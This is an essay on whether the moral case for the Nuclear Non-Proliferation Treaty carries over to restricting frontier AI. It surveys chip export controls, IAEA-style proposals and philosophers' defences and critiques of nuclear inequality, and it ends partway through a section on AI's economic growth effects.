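# Moral differences between restricting nuclear weapons and restricting general-purpose AI

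## Nuclear nonproliferation and the proposed limits on AI

Nonproliferation is the policy of keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. For nuclear weapons, its main instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, and nearly all members have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Since 2023, the heads of several AI companies and some scholars of arms control have proposed limits on artificial intelligence that borrow from the NPT or from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with it.

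As a member of the NPT, Brazil may not build a nuclear bomb, but it may run nuclear power stations, and it does. Suppose it also had to promise not to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), or not to let anyone in the country use one. That promise would reach beyond weapons to programmers, hospitals, banks and universities, because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of an economy and that keeps improving. Frontier models, unlike bombs, are not built to destroy, but some of the people who build them fear that a later one could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, or more. Whether the ethics of prohibiting nuclear weapons also apply to prohibiting frontier models depends on how one weighs these differences against that danger.

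### What the NPT forbids, and to whom

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides states into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later tests a nuclear weapon. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The majority cannot easily change the definition, since an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

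The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives different duties to nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states promise under Article I not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them, but they do not promise to stop making their own. The other states promise under Article II not to receive nuclear weapons, manufacture them or seek help in manufacturing them, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities under Article III. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept such safeguards.

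Excluded states are those that a restriction forbids or prevents from building or using what others have. In return, they get two things, the first of which is peaceful nuclear technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it obliges those who can to help the others, with due regard for developing regions. In 1968 governments still thought nuclear explosions could have peaceful uses, so Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions, without the devices themselves, at a price that excludes research and development costs. Both articles presuppose separability, the degree to which a rule can block the dangerous uses of a technology while the peaceful ones continue.

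The treaty also requires every party, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and the state must tell the UN Security Council what those events are. The treaty originally ran for twenty-five years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

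According to the IAEA's published record, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN in 1968, and 21 states abstained, including India, Argentina, France and Brazil. The main philosophical argument for such an unequal arrangement is that more nuclear states mean more danger for all states, including those without nuclear weapons.

### What a restriction on AI can deny

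Proposals to restrict AI differ in what they would deny excluded states, which could face anything from delayed access to no access at all.

Chips are the first link in the chain because they supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models. The United States already limits exports to China of frontier chips and the machines that make them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead in AI and wants allied democracies to adopt similar ones. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A state without chips cannot easily build its own models or run them at scale at home, but it may still be able to rent access to somebody else's.

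A limit on large training runs would work differently, since a state could own plenty of chips and still be barred from training models above a certain size. Such limits are only proposals. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that any effort above a threshold of capability or compute should answer to an international authority with powers to inspect, audit and restrict deployment; International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes the passage. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would carry on without licences or audits, as Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* explains.

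A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight, and nobody can recall it. Many developers keep their weights private for commercial reasons, and Amodei wants the law to require strong security against theft. No international agreement stops a company from publishing its weights. A state that lacks the weights can still buy the model's services, but the owner can change the terms.

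Finally, a government can deny another state the use of a finished model, which leaves that state with none of the model's benefits. There is at least one precedent. In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to it, according to Inc. Russia.

Any of these limits could be a two-tier rule, which lets some states keep a technology and denies it to the rest, or a universal ban, which forbids it to every state. The NPT is a two-tier rule with a promise of eventual disarmament. Amodei's June essay proposes another, in which a coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. His rule is more open than the treaty's, since a state could join the coalition by meeting its standards, while the NPT lets only states that tested a bomb before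 1967 keep nuclear weapons. A 2023 open letter, which Elon Musk signed, came closer to a universal ban by urging all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic has said that a real halt would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes those conditions and doubts that anyone can meet them.

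OpenAI's proposed authority fits neither description neatly. It would apply one threshold to everyone, and it would inspect whoever has the most powerful systems, whereas the NPT's compulsory inspections fall on states without nuclear weapons. People who talk about "an IAEA for AI" rarely mention this difference. It matters because much of the resentment toward the NPT comes from states that must accept inspections from which nuclear-armed states are exempt.

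### Who makes the comparison

Amodei has made the nuclear comparison most bluntly. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that selling chips to China on the grounds that this spreads American technology was "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He had already made the comparison at Davos earlier that month (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). By June, he had written that AI reshapes geopolitics as nuclear weapons did, possibly more so. For domestic regulation, he thought cars, aircraft and drugs were better models for now, but he left open the possibility that the most powerful systems might soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material.

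Altman uses the comparison for a different purpose. In a speech in Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and warned that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin (NDTV, *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others*, 2026). So he wants international inspection without a monopoly on the technology. In October he reportedly told OpenAI's staff that he favoured an IAEA-style body over two other ways the race might end, which Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) describes, relaying a report by The Information. In one, which Altman called terrible, a single company gets so far ahead that it can cut its rivals off from chips. In the other, which he named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories merge into one organisation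 modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, that organisation would supply frontier models to the participating countries. This resembles the bargain in Article V, under which states would receive the service while someone else kept the device. Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as a model.

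Specialists in nonproliferation have also begun to take the comparison seriously. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the frontier laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the French and British foreign ministers called for public rules, while the United States opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

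The best-known dissenter is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. He told a Stanford class that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and that he advocates them to his family, his children and people he loves, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). Elsewhere he said that "no one needs atomic bombs, everyone needs AI" (TweakTown, *NVIDIA CEO on sovereign AI for countries*).

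There is a real moral point in this. Few people are worse off because their country has no bomb, at least in their daily lives, and a great many could be worse off without AI. But Huang is talking about one processor in one household, and the controls that Amodei defends are aimed at the quantities that fill a data centre. Nobody proposes to keep a GPU from Huang's children. He also disputes the danger itself: Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, quotes him as saying that fears of an existential threat are "not grounded on science". That is a separate claim. Someone could accept that everyone needs AI and still think that it might kill a great many people. (Nvidia earns money from sales that Amodei wants to stop, and Anthropic competes with laboratories that would buy the chips. Neither fact settles who is right.)

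### What scholars use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy usually object that the two technologies are too different, because AI is software, develops quickly, and is led by private companies, and because no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Hatz replies that most of the uses she found do not depend on close similarity. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others look for warnings. A third group uses the analogy to make radical ideas respectable, arguing that if American officials could seriously propose in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear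 work under an international monopoly, a similar proposal for compute is at least worth discussing.

This seems right as a defence of the literature, but it does not help anyone who wants to apply the moral justification for nuclear restrictions to AI. A warning from history can be useful because the cases differ, but an argument of the form "it was right to deny states the bomb, so it is right to deny them frontier AI" works only if the facts that made the first denial right also hold for AI. None of Hatz's four areas is the ethics of exclusion, though she does note the criticism that a club of advanced states would deepen global stratification, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. She also reports one explanation for the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. On the same account, the NPT became possible only once the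 superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. This explains why the powerful states agreed, but it does little to show whether the others had reason to.

### Objections that a restriction would fail, and that it would be wrong

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, make the most developed case against the comparison, naming three differences.

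- **Generality.** The most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in every sector, most of them commercial.
- **Excludable inputs.** A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and which a few suppliers can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Smugglers already move those into China, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs.
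- **Continuous strategic value.** A state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. AI is more like the combustion engine, with an advantage that grows by degrees as performance improves.

The third difference is less certain than the others. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Amodei does not think such a lead requires superintelligence. He expects that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If so, a difference of degree in AI would matter about as much as having or lacking a bomb.

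Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governing AI on nuclear lines is "unlikely to succeed". This is mainly a claim about feasibility, as are most objections in this debate. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US defence think tank, published an argument that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey. Quartz pointed to the IAEA's mixed record, including North Korea's expulsion of the agency's inspectors.

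One way to separate practical objections from moral ones is to suppose that the restriction works perfectly, with no smuggling, cheating or hidden training runs, and ask whether anyone still has a complaint. The objection about excludable inputs disappears, since it was only about leaks. The objection based on generality remains and gets stronger, because a more effective restriction cuts the excluded state off more completely from medicine, software and science. Horowitz and Kahn use generality to argue that control will not hold, but it is also the best premise for arguing that control would be unjust. The objection based on continuous value remains in part. If there is no sharp line between having AI and lacking it, somebody must choose how far behind the excluded states have to stay, and those states can ask who chose and why.

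Whether a restriction works affects whether it is justified. One that imposes real losses but cannot reduce the danger is hard to justify to the people who bear those losses. NIPP's complaint is therefore partly moral, because if only the honest comply, they carry the burden while cheats gain an advantage. But a restriction is not right just because it works. Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose the self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. If they are right, their complaint would be stronger the better the body worked.

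## The moral case for denying states nuclear weapons

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration and wondered at the time whether his work was morally justified. He had studied moral philosophy at Oxford, and he went back to it after leaving government. In 1985 he defended the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in an essay titled "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". The title refers to the main difficulty in defending the treaty, which is that it treats states unequally. He published *Nuclear Ethics* in 1986 and returned to its arguments in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023).

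Nye judges a policy by its motives, means and consequences, which include damage to rules and institutions. So when a state seeks nuclear weapons, he considers both the harm those weapons might do and what would happen if the rule against acquiring them broke down.

Lee (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement*, connects Nye's essay to the philosopher John Rawls's view that a society may allow economic and social inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off members. Applied to states, the test is whether those without the bomb do better under the NPT than they otherwise would. The answer depends on the alternative. They probably do better than they would if any state could build a bomb, and worse than they would if no state had one. Nye compares the treaty with further proliferation because he thinks abolition is out of reach for now. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of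 how to build a bomb, and nine very different governments would have to disarm together.

### The defence in five premises

Put together from Nye and from later writers, the defence runs as follows.

1. More nuclear-armed states mean a higher chance of nuclear war.
2. A state without the bomb loses little that its people need.
3. It can still use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.
4. It gains from the restriction, because its rivals must do without the bomb too.
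5. It agreed to the restriction, and the armed states promised to disarm in return.

Therefore it is right to deny the bomb to states that lack it, even while five others keep theirs.

That conclusion makes two claims, one about the states that must abstain and one about the five that need not. Premises 1, 2 and 4 support the first. If more nuclear-armed states did not increase the danger, there would be no reason to override a state's own judgement about how to defend itself. If a state's people badly needed nuclear weapons, everyone else would be gaining safety by denying them something they needed. If a state's rivals could acquire nuclear weapons while it could not, the rule would make it less safe.

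Premise 3 strengthens the case but isn't essential to it. A rule that took away reactors along with bombs would hurt some countries badly, but it might still be justified if the danger were great enough.

Premise 5 matters mostly to the other claim, that the five may keep their weapons. If the United States breaks its promise, it weakens the case for its own exemption. But an Egyptian bomb would endanger Egypt's neighbours whether or not Egypt had signed a treaty, and whether or not the United States was disarming.

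### Whether more possessors mean more danger

Nye gives three reasons for premise 1. As more states acquire nuclear weapons, an accidental or inadvertent launch becomes more likely, crises become harder to manage because more parties are involved, and it becomes harder to set up controls that might one day reduce the role of these weapons. The number of possible confrontations also grows faster than the number of states. Nine armed states make 36 pairs, while the 25 that John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 would have made 300. (Most of those pairs would have had no quarrel, so the figure exaggerates the problem.)

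The spread of nuclear weapons also causes harms short of war. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, points out that people in countries neighbouring a new nuclear state have to live in fear of extermination, that new nuclear states tend to help others acquire the bomb, and that a repressive government with nuclear weapons can ignore foreign pressure over how it treats its own citizens.

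Even a small change in the yearly risk of nuclear war matters over time. Nye cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and each year falls to 80 per cent of the previous year's level, the chances for all future years add up to 5 per cent (0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.05). If the chance instead stays at 1 per cent, and each year is independent of the others, war becomes more likely than not within seventy years. Nye doubts that the years are independent, because leaders learn from close calls, as they did from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The long-run danger still depends heavily on whether the yearly risk is falling, and in his view, new possessors of nuclear weapons raise it.

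The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that the spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. In "The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better" (1981), he argued that the bomb had made the great powers prudent and would do the same for regional rivals. Nye cannot simply dismiss this argument, because he accepts the part about the great powers. He likens the bomb to a crystal ball. If the leaders of August 1914 had been able to see 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed, they might not have gone to war. He also thinks that deterrence has contributed to the longest period without a great-power war in four hundred years. If deterrence works between Washington and Moscow, it is fair to ask why it should not work between Delhi and Islamabad.

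Nye answers that some regions have more civil wars and coups, weaker civilian control of the army, or less secure communications, so deterrence is more likely to fail there. He also argues that a state acquiring nuclear weapons passes through a "valley of vulnerability", in which it may be less secure than before. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Lee notes that Waltz's argument works best when both opponents have nuclear weapons, which suggests a risk of preventive nuclear war while only one has them. Waltz thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons had spread slowly.

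The point about transition is the stronger of these replies, since it applies to any new possessor, however well governed. The point about unstable regions fits badly with the treaty's distinction between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. China is one of the five permitted powers, yet in 1969 Mao set off hydrogen bombs in its western deserts while a million Soviet troops were massed at the border. The United States is another, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and one in two. Premise 1 is therefore more convincing as a claim about how many states have the bomb than about which states are fit to have it. In that form it also counts against existing arsenals.

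The historical record cannot settle the dispute with Waltz, because few states have had nuclear weapons and no two of them have fought a nuclear war. But wrongly denying a state nuclear weapons is easier to correct than wrongly allowing them. A state that abstains can decide to build them later, whereas South Africa is the only country that has built its own bombs and then dismantled them.

### Why most states chose not to build the bomb

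In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Three years later a secret American study named eight states that might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built the bomb. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten further candidates, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since.

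Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, tells this history in the magazine Asterisk. He concludes that only nine states have nuclear weapons because the vast majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. For many of them, the obstacle was not technical. Nye had already observed in his 1981 essay *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* that nuclear technology had reached more than forty nations but only a small fraction had chosen weapons.

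The best evidence for premise 2 is that many governments that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. Each has presumably decided that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Governments can misjudge this, but it is unlikely that so many of them, over so many decades, have all given up something their people could not do without.

The evidence has limits, though, because the choice was never between the bomb and nothing. Robichaud gives four reasons for restraint:

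- The superpowers offered protection to allies that did without a bomb of their own.
- Export controls and inspections made a weapons programme slower and more expensive.
- Sanctions, and sometimes air strikes, threatened states that cheated.
- A norm grew up against acquiring nuclear weapons, alongside the taboo against using them.

Protection by an ally made a national arsenal less valuable, while controls and threats made one harder and riskier to acquire. West Germany and Japan gave up having their own bombs but kept nuclear deterrence, because the American arsenal protected them. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), counts this among the main grievances of non-nuclear states outside any such "umbrella", which have to rely on norms, law and morality for their protection. Where a state abstained because it feared sanctions or bombing, its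 choice is evidence about the threat, but very little evidence about how much the state lost.

Robichaud says that two dozen states have also kept some capacity to build the bomb as a hedge. Lee cites a newspaper report that in 1994 Sweden was still preserving a thirty-year-old capacity to make nuclear weapons at short notice, although it belonged to the NPT. Going without nuclear weapons is less of a sacrifice for a state that can build them quickly if it needs them.

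Latin America offers better support for the defence. Argentina and Brazil both had active weapons programmes when the NPT opened, and neither joined at first. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Robichaud thinks such zones let neighbours reassure one another and avoid arms races that none of them wanted. If so, how much a state loses by abstaining depends partly on who else abstains, and premise 2 is easier to defend where premise 4 is true.

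The history suggests that most states have lost little by going without nuclear weapons, provided that an ally protected them or their rivals also went without. It does not show that a state with a nuclear-armed enemy and no dependable ally would lose little by doing the same.

### States under threat

In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine agreed to return the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia, and Russia, Britain and the United States assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye (2022) called it too simple to think that the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe. He later explained that they were not ready for Ukraine to use, and that reworking the nuclear material would have taken time and expertise and might have brought Russian intervention sooner. This is a good reason to doubt that nuclear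 weapons would have saved Ukraine, but it does not show that Ukraine gave up little.

In *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation*, the political theorist Thomas Doyle (2010) goes further and argues that a state may sometimes build nuclear weapons in defiance of the treaty. He starts from Kant, whose followers had been among the sternest critics of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s they argued that if it is wrong to wage nuclear war, it is also wrong to intend or threaten it. Doyle thinks they relied too heavily on principles for an ideal world in which others do their duty, and he asks what a state may do when others do not.

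Doyle's main case is Iran. Iraq used chemical weapons during its 1980–88 war with Iran, and the UN Security Council stayed silent when Iran complained. Some Iranian leaders concluded that only nuclear weapons would deter their enemies. Doyle argues that building them could be permissible for a state like Iran, though only under strict conditions. He adds that if this can be permissible under so rigorous a moral theory, we should expect it to be permissible under less rigorous ones too.

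That last step seems too quick. Someone who judges mainly by outcomes may be more lenient than Kant about lying but stricter about a new arsenal, because other states might respond by building their own. Nye (2024), in *Is nuclear proliferation back*, reports a widespread fear that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow Iran. Doyle himself cites scholars who expect Egypt to be among the first to follow.

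Bass also leaves room for exceptions, and he makes them very narrow. His least bad new possessor would:

- arm only in self-defence, against a radical enemy whose victory would destroy liberal norms;
- have exhausted every reasonable conventional or diplomatic option;
- answer to its own people;
- refuse to use the bomb for blackmail or help others to acquire it;
- avoid destabilising weapons and work to disarm quickly.

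Few states could meet this standard, but if even one could, premises 1 to 4 support a strong presumption against new nuclear weapons rather than an absolute prohibition. The treaty's withdrawal clause leaves some room for exceptions. Lee would prefer to make exceptions unnecessary by guaranteeing threatened states' security. Given Ukraine's experience with the Budapest Memorandum, a threatened state would want to know exactly what a guarantee obliged others to do.

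Premise 4 is weakest in the Middle East. Egypt joined the NPT and has no nuclear weapons, while Israel never joined and has them. Tannenwald quotes an Egyptian ambassador, Hisham Badr, who said his region felt it had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". Egypt still benefits because Saudi Arabia and Iran are not supposed to acquire nuclear weapons, but Israel, the nuclear rival that matters most to Egypt, already has them.

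### The charge of nuclear apartheid

Other critics object to the treaty on principle, whatever threats a state faces. The best-known statement of this objection is "Against Nuclear Apartheid", which Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, the year of India's second round of tests. The title compares the treaty to white rule in South Africa. K. Subrahmanyam, India's leading strategic thinker, also complained of a nuclear apartheid imposed on non-white nations. The defence minister, George Fernandes, conceded that an atom bomb was morally unacceptable but asked why five states that had it should tell India what weapons to have.

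The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty face a dilemma in denying the bomb to others. If nuclear deterrence keeps them safe, Indians can ask why it would not keep India safe, but if the bomb is too dangerous for anyone to own, the five should not own it either.

Bass calls this the argument from consistency and gives five replies:

- One person's fraud does not entitle everyone else to commit fraud.
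- Decent societies restrict dangerous things, as California and Maryland do with flamethrowers.
- Breaking a norm does not abolish it, since life is still precious after a murder.
- The argument takes for granted that a country is better off with the bomb.
- The remedy for a racist world order is a fairer set of policies, and nuclear weapons lift nobody out of poverty.

To support the fourth reply, Bass imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962 while keeping the bomb from everyone else for openly racist reasons. He says the survivors would feel more relief than outrage. He also asks where consistency would stop. Mao's government was consistent when, after China's first test, it proposed to help Indonesia get the bomb as well.

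These replies defeat the claim that India could have a bomb simply because China had one, but they do not justify China's bomb. A town that banned flamethrowers for everyone except the five families who already owned them could not justify the exemption just by saying that flamethrowers are dangerous. Bass would probably agree. He grants that people may complain about a restriction that is arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, he accepts that the present distribution of nuclear weapons is largely arbitrary, and he thinks that much of the case against new arsenals also obliges the existing owners to disarm.

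Some conservatives suspect that talk of fairness is only cover for states that want the bomb. Christopher Ford, in New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, finds it striking that people make moral arguments about nuclear weapons when they have seldom done so about other technologies. Tannenwald answers that states with no interest in building the bomb also regularly complain of unfairness. That is good evidence that these states mean it, though they could still be wrong.

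### The promise to disarm

Tannenwald argues that a treaty can impose unequal duties if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is the nuclear-armed states' promise to disarm. She says the end of the inequality "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Her main criticism is that a regime meant to disarm the world has become a way of managing the status quo for the benefit of the nuclear powers.

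Existing inspection arrangements partly support her view. The IAEA checks that states without the bomb are not building one, but no comparable body checks whether the armed states are disarming. The United States and the other armed powers have rejected proposals to create one. The peaceful uses in premise 3 have also come under pressure, because some plants can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. The United Arab Emirates agreed to give up making its own fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation, and advocates of nonproliferation called this the "gold standard". South Korea, already without a bomb, resented American pressure to accept similar terms when Japan did not have to.

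The United States also made an exception for India, agreeing to civil nuclear trade even though India was outside the treaty, was keeping its bombs and could build more. Tannenwald thinks this persuaded many non-nuclear states that the West objects to certain countries having nuclear weapons rather than to the weapons themselves. Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it.

The armed states can point to large reductions, from some fifty thousand warheads worldwide at the Cold War peak to about thirteen thousand in 2023, according to Nye. But the recent trend is worse. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Tannenwald had considered even that treaty modest, especially since the Obama administration committed to modernising the American arsenal at the same time. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks,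 Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the campaign group ICAN puts spending on nuclear arsenals at $118.8 billion in 2025, up 19 per cent in a year. At the forum Karim covers, the Italian MP Laura Boldrini said that some of the weapons now being paid for are meant to operate until 2085 or later, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to disarm soon.

The parties to the NPT held another Review Conference in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) criticises them for failing to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The same issue of the association's magazine includes "Out of the Ashes", an article on re-energising the treaty.

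Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, called non-compliance by the armed states "unacceptable and lawless". The moral charge is easier to make than the legal one, because Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. A government can break an open-ended promise by plainly not intending to keep it, and ordering weapons for the 2080s invites that suspicion. The armed states reply that they cannot disarm until the problem of proliferation is solved, but many other states will not accept stricter rules against proliferation until the armed states disarm.

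States' consent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not justify letting only five of them keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Lee suggests that states may have agreed to a strict reading of the treaty, not the looser one that lasting inequality requires. If so, their consent supports little more than a temporary exemption for the five.

None of this gives Egypt or Brazil a right to the bomb. Premises 1, 2 and 4 would still count against their having it even if the five never dismantled another warhead. But the five would then have no good claim to be exempt from the rule they were enforcing, and they would find it harder to get help enforcing it. Tannenwald argues that non-nuclear states resisted tougher inspections and showed less concern about Iran and North Korea partly because they thought the burdens were unfair, though she accepts that security and commercial interests also played a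 part.

### The tests for AI

If AI fails test 1, 2 or 4 below, the nuclear argument does not justify denying AI to more states, and anyone defending that policy would need a different argument. Test 5 determines whether some states may keep what the others must give up. Test 3 matters more for AI than for nuclear technology because so much of what people want from AI is peaceful.

1. Does the chance of catastrophe rise as more states build or use frontier AI?
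2. Can the people of an excluded state do without it and lose little that they need?
3. Can they still have the peaceful uses while the dangerous ones are blocked?
4. Does each excluded state gain enough from the exclusion of its rivals to make up for its own?
5. Have the excluded states agreed, and have the leading states made a believable promise to end their own exemption?

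## What a state loses when it is denied bombs, and when it is denied AI

Economists call a good positional if its value to the owner depends on others having less of it. Standing up at a football match improves your view only while the people in front stay seated. Glasses are not positional, because they help the wearer read however many other people own a pair. Nuclear weapons are mostly positional, whereas AI is mostly not. This is probably the largest moral difference between denying a state one and denying it the other, because it determines how much of the state's loss is offset when its rivals are denied the same thing.

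Suppose two rival states could each have a technology. Let A be the benefit a state gets from it whatever its rival has, and let P be both the added advantage of being the only one with it and the harm of being the only one without it. A state then gets A if both have the technology, 0 if neither does, and −P if only its rival does. Compared with both having it, a state therefore loses A + P under a rule that denies the technology to it alone, but only A under a rule that denies it to both.

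When two well-matched rivals are both denied bombs, each loses little or even gains, because an arsenal costs money, can go off by accident and frightens the neighbours. Argentina and Brazil each gave up a weapons programme, and the fact that the other did the same made up for most of what each lost.

For AI, A includes quicker medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and software that would otherwise take weeks to write. If Brazil lost these, denying them to Argentina too would restore none of them. Brazil might even lose more, because knowledge crosses borders. A drug that Argentine chemists discover with AI also cures Brazilians, and a ban on everyone would prevent that discovery. For science and medicine, then, a state may do worse under a universal ban than under a rule that excludes it alone, whereas with bombs it usually does better under the universal ban.

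### Where the contrast is weaker

Part of the bomb's value is not positional, because a weak state may want it as protection against a strong neighbour's army as well as its bombs. Suppose Russia had scrapped its own arsenal when Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads. Ukraine would still have had a neighbour with nearly three times as many people and a far larger army, and no weapon terrible enough to keep that army out. So A was not zero for Ukraine, even if Nye is right that those particular warheads would not have helped. Russia kept its bombs, so Ukraine did not get P back either. Horowitz and Kahn's AI Frontiers article cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in 2025 as a sign of how much even a crude first bomb matters.

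Some of AI's value is positional. Horowitz and Kahn expect armed forces to use it for intelligence, autonomous systems and predicting when equipment will fail. An army gains from these uses partly because the enemy lacks them. When the same model serves both hospitals and armies, it is hard to give a state the medical uses and withhold the military ones. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists this convergence of economic and military motives among eight reasons why states will find AI harder to restrain than earlier weapons.

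Some of AI's commercial value also comes at other people's expense. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that rich countries may use AI to make goods and run call centres at home instead of buying from low-wage countries. The post repeats an estimate that automation could remove 60 per cent of the jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030, which looks high with four years to go. Xin and Yoshida (2026) model a less obvious effect in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*. Advanced economies adopt AI early and grow at once, while the cost of capital rises for countries that adopt it later. Those countries grow more slowly at first, before they benefit from AI themselves. Xin and Yoshida think the divergence would be temporary but could last a long time.

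If so, a state without AI could be worse off than if nobody had AI. A universal ban would at least spare it that harm, but a two-tier rule would leave the garment worker in Dhaka exposed to competition from AI and deny her country the gains that might have paid for her retraining.

Even with these qualifications, bombs and AI still differ, but only in their proportions of P and A. Bombs are mostly P, with some A for a weak state that has a strong enemy. AI is a mixture, and its share of A depends on how much it adds to what a country can produce.

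### Estimates of AI's effect on growth

The NPT does not require countries to give up nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country that had to give it up could burn gas or build wind turbines instead, and would lose only whatever advantage nuclear power had in cost and reliability. Energy is also just one input to an economy, whereas the estimates for AI concern everything an economy produces. Those estimates range from about a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to nearly thirty points.

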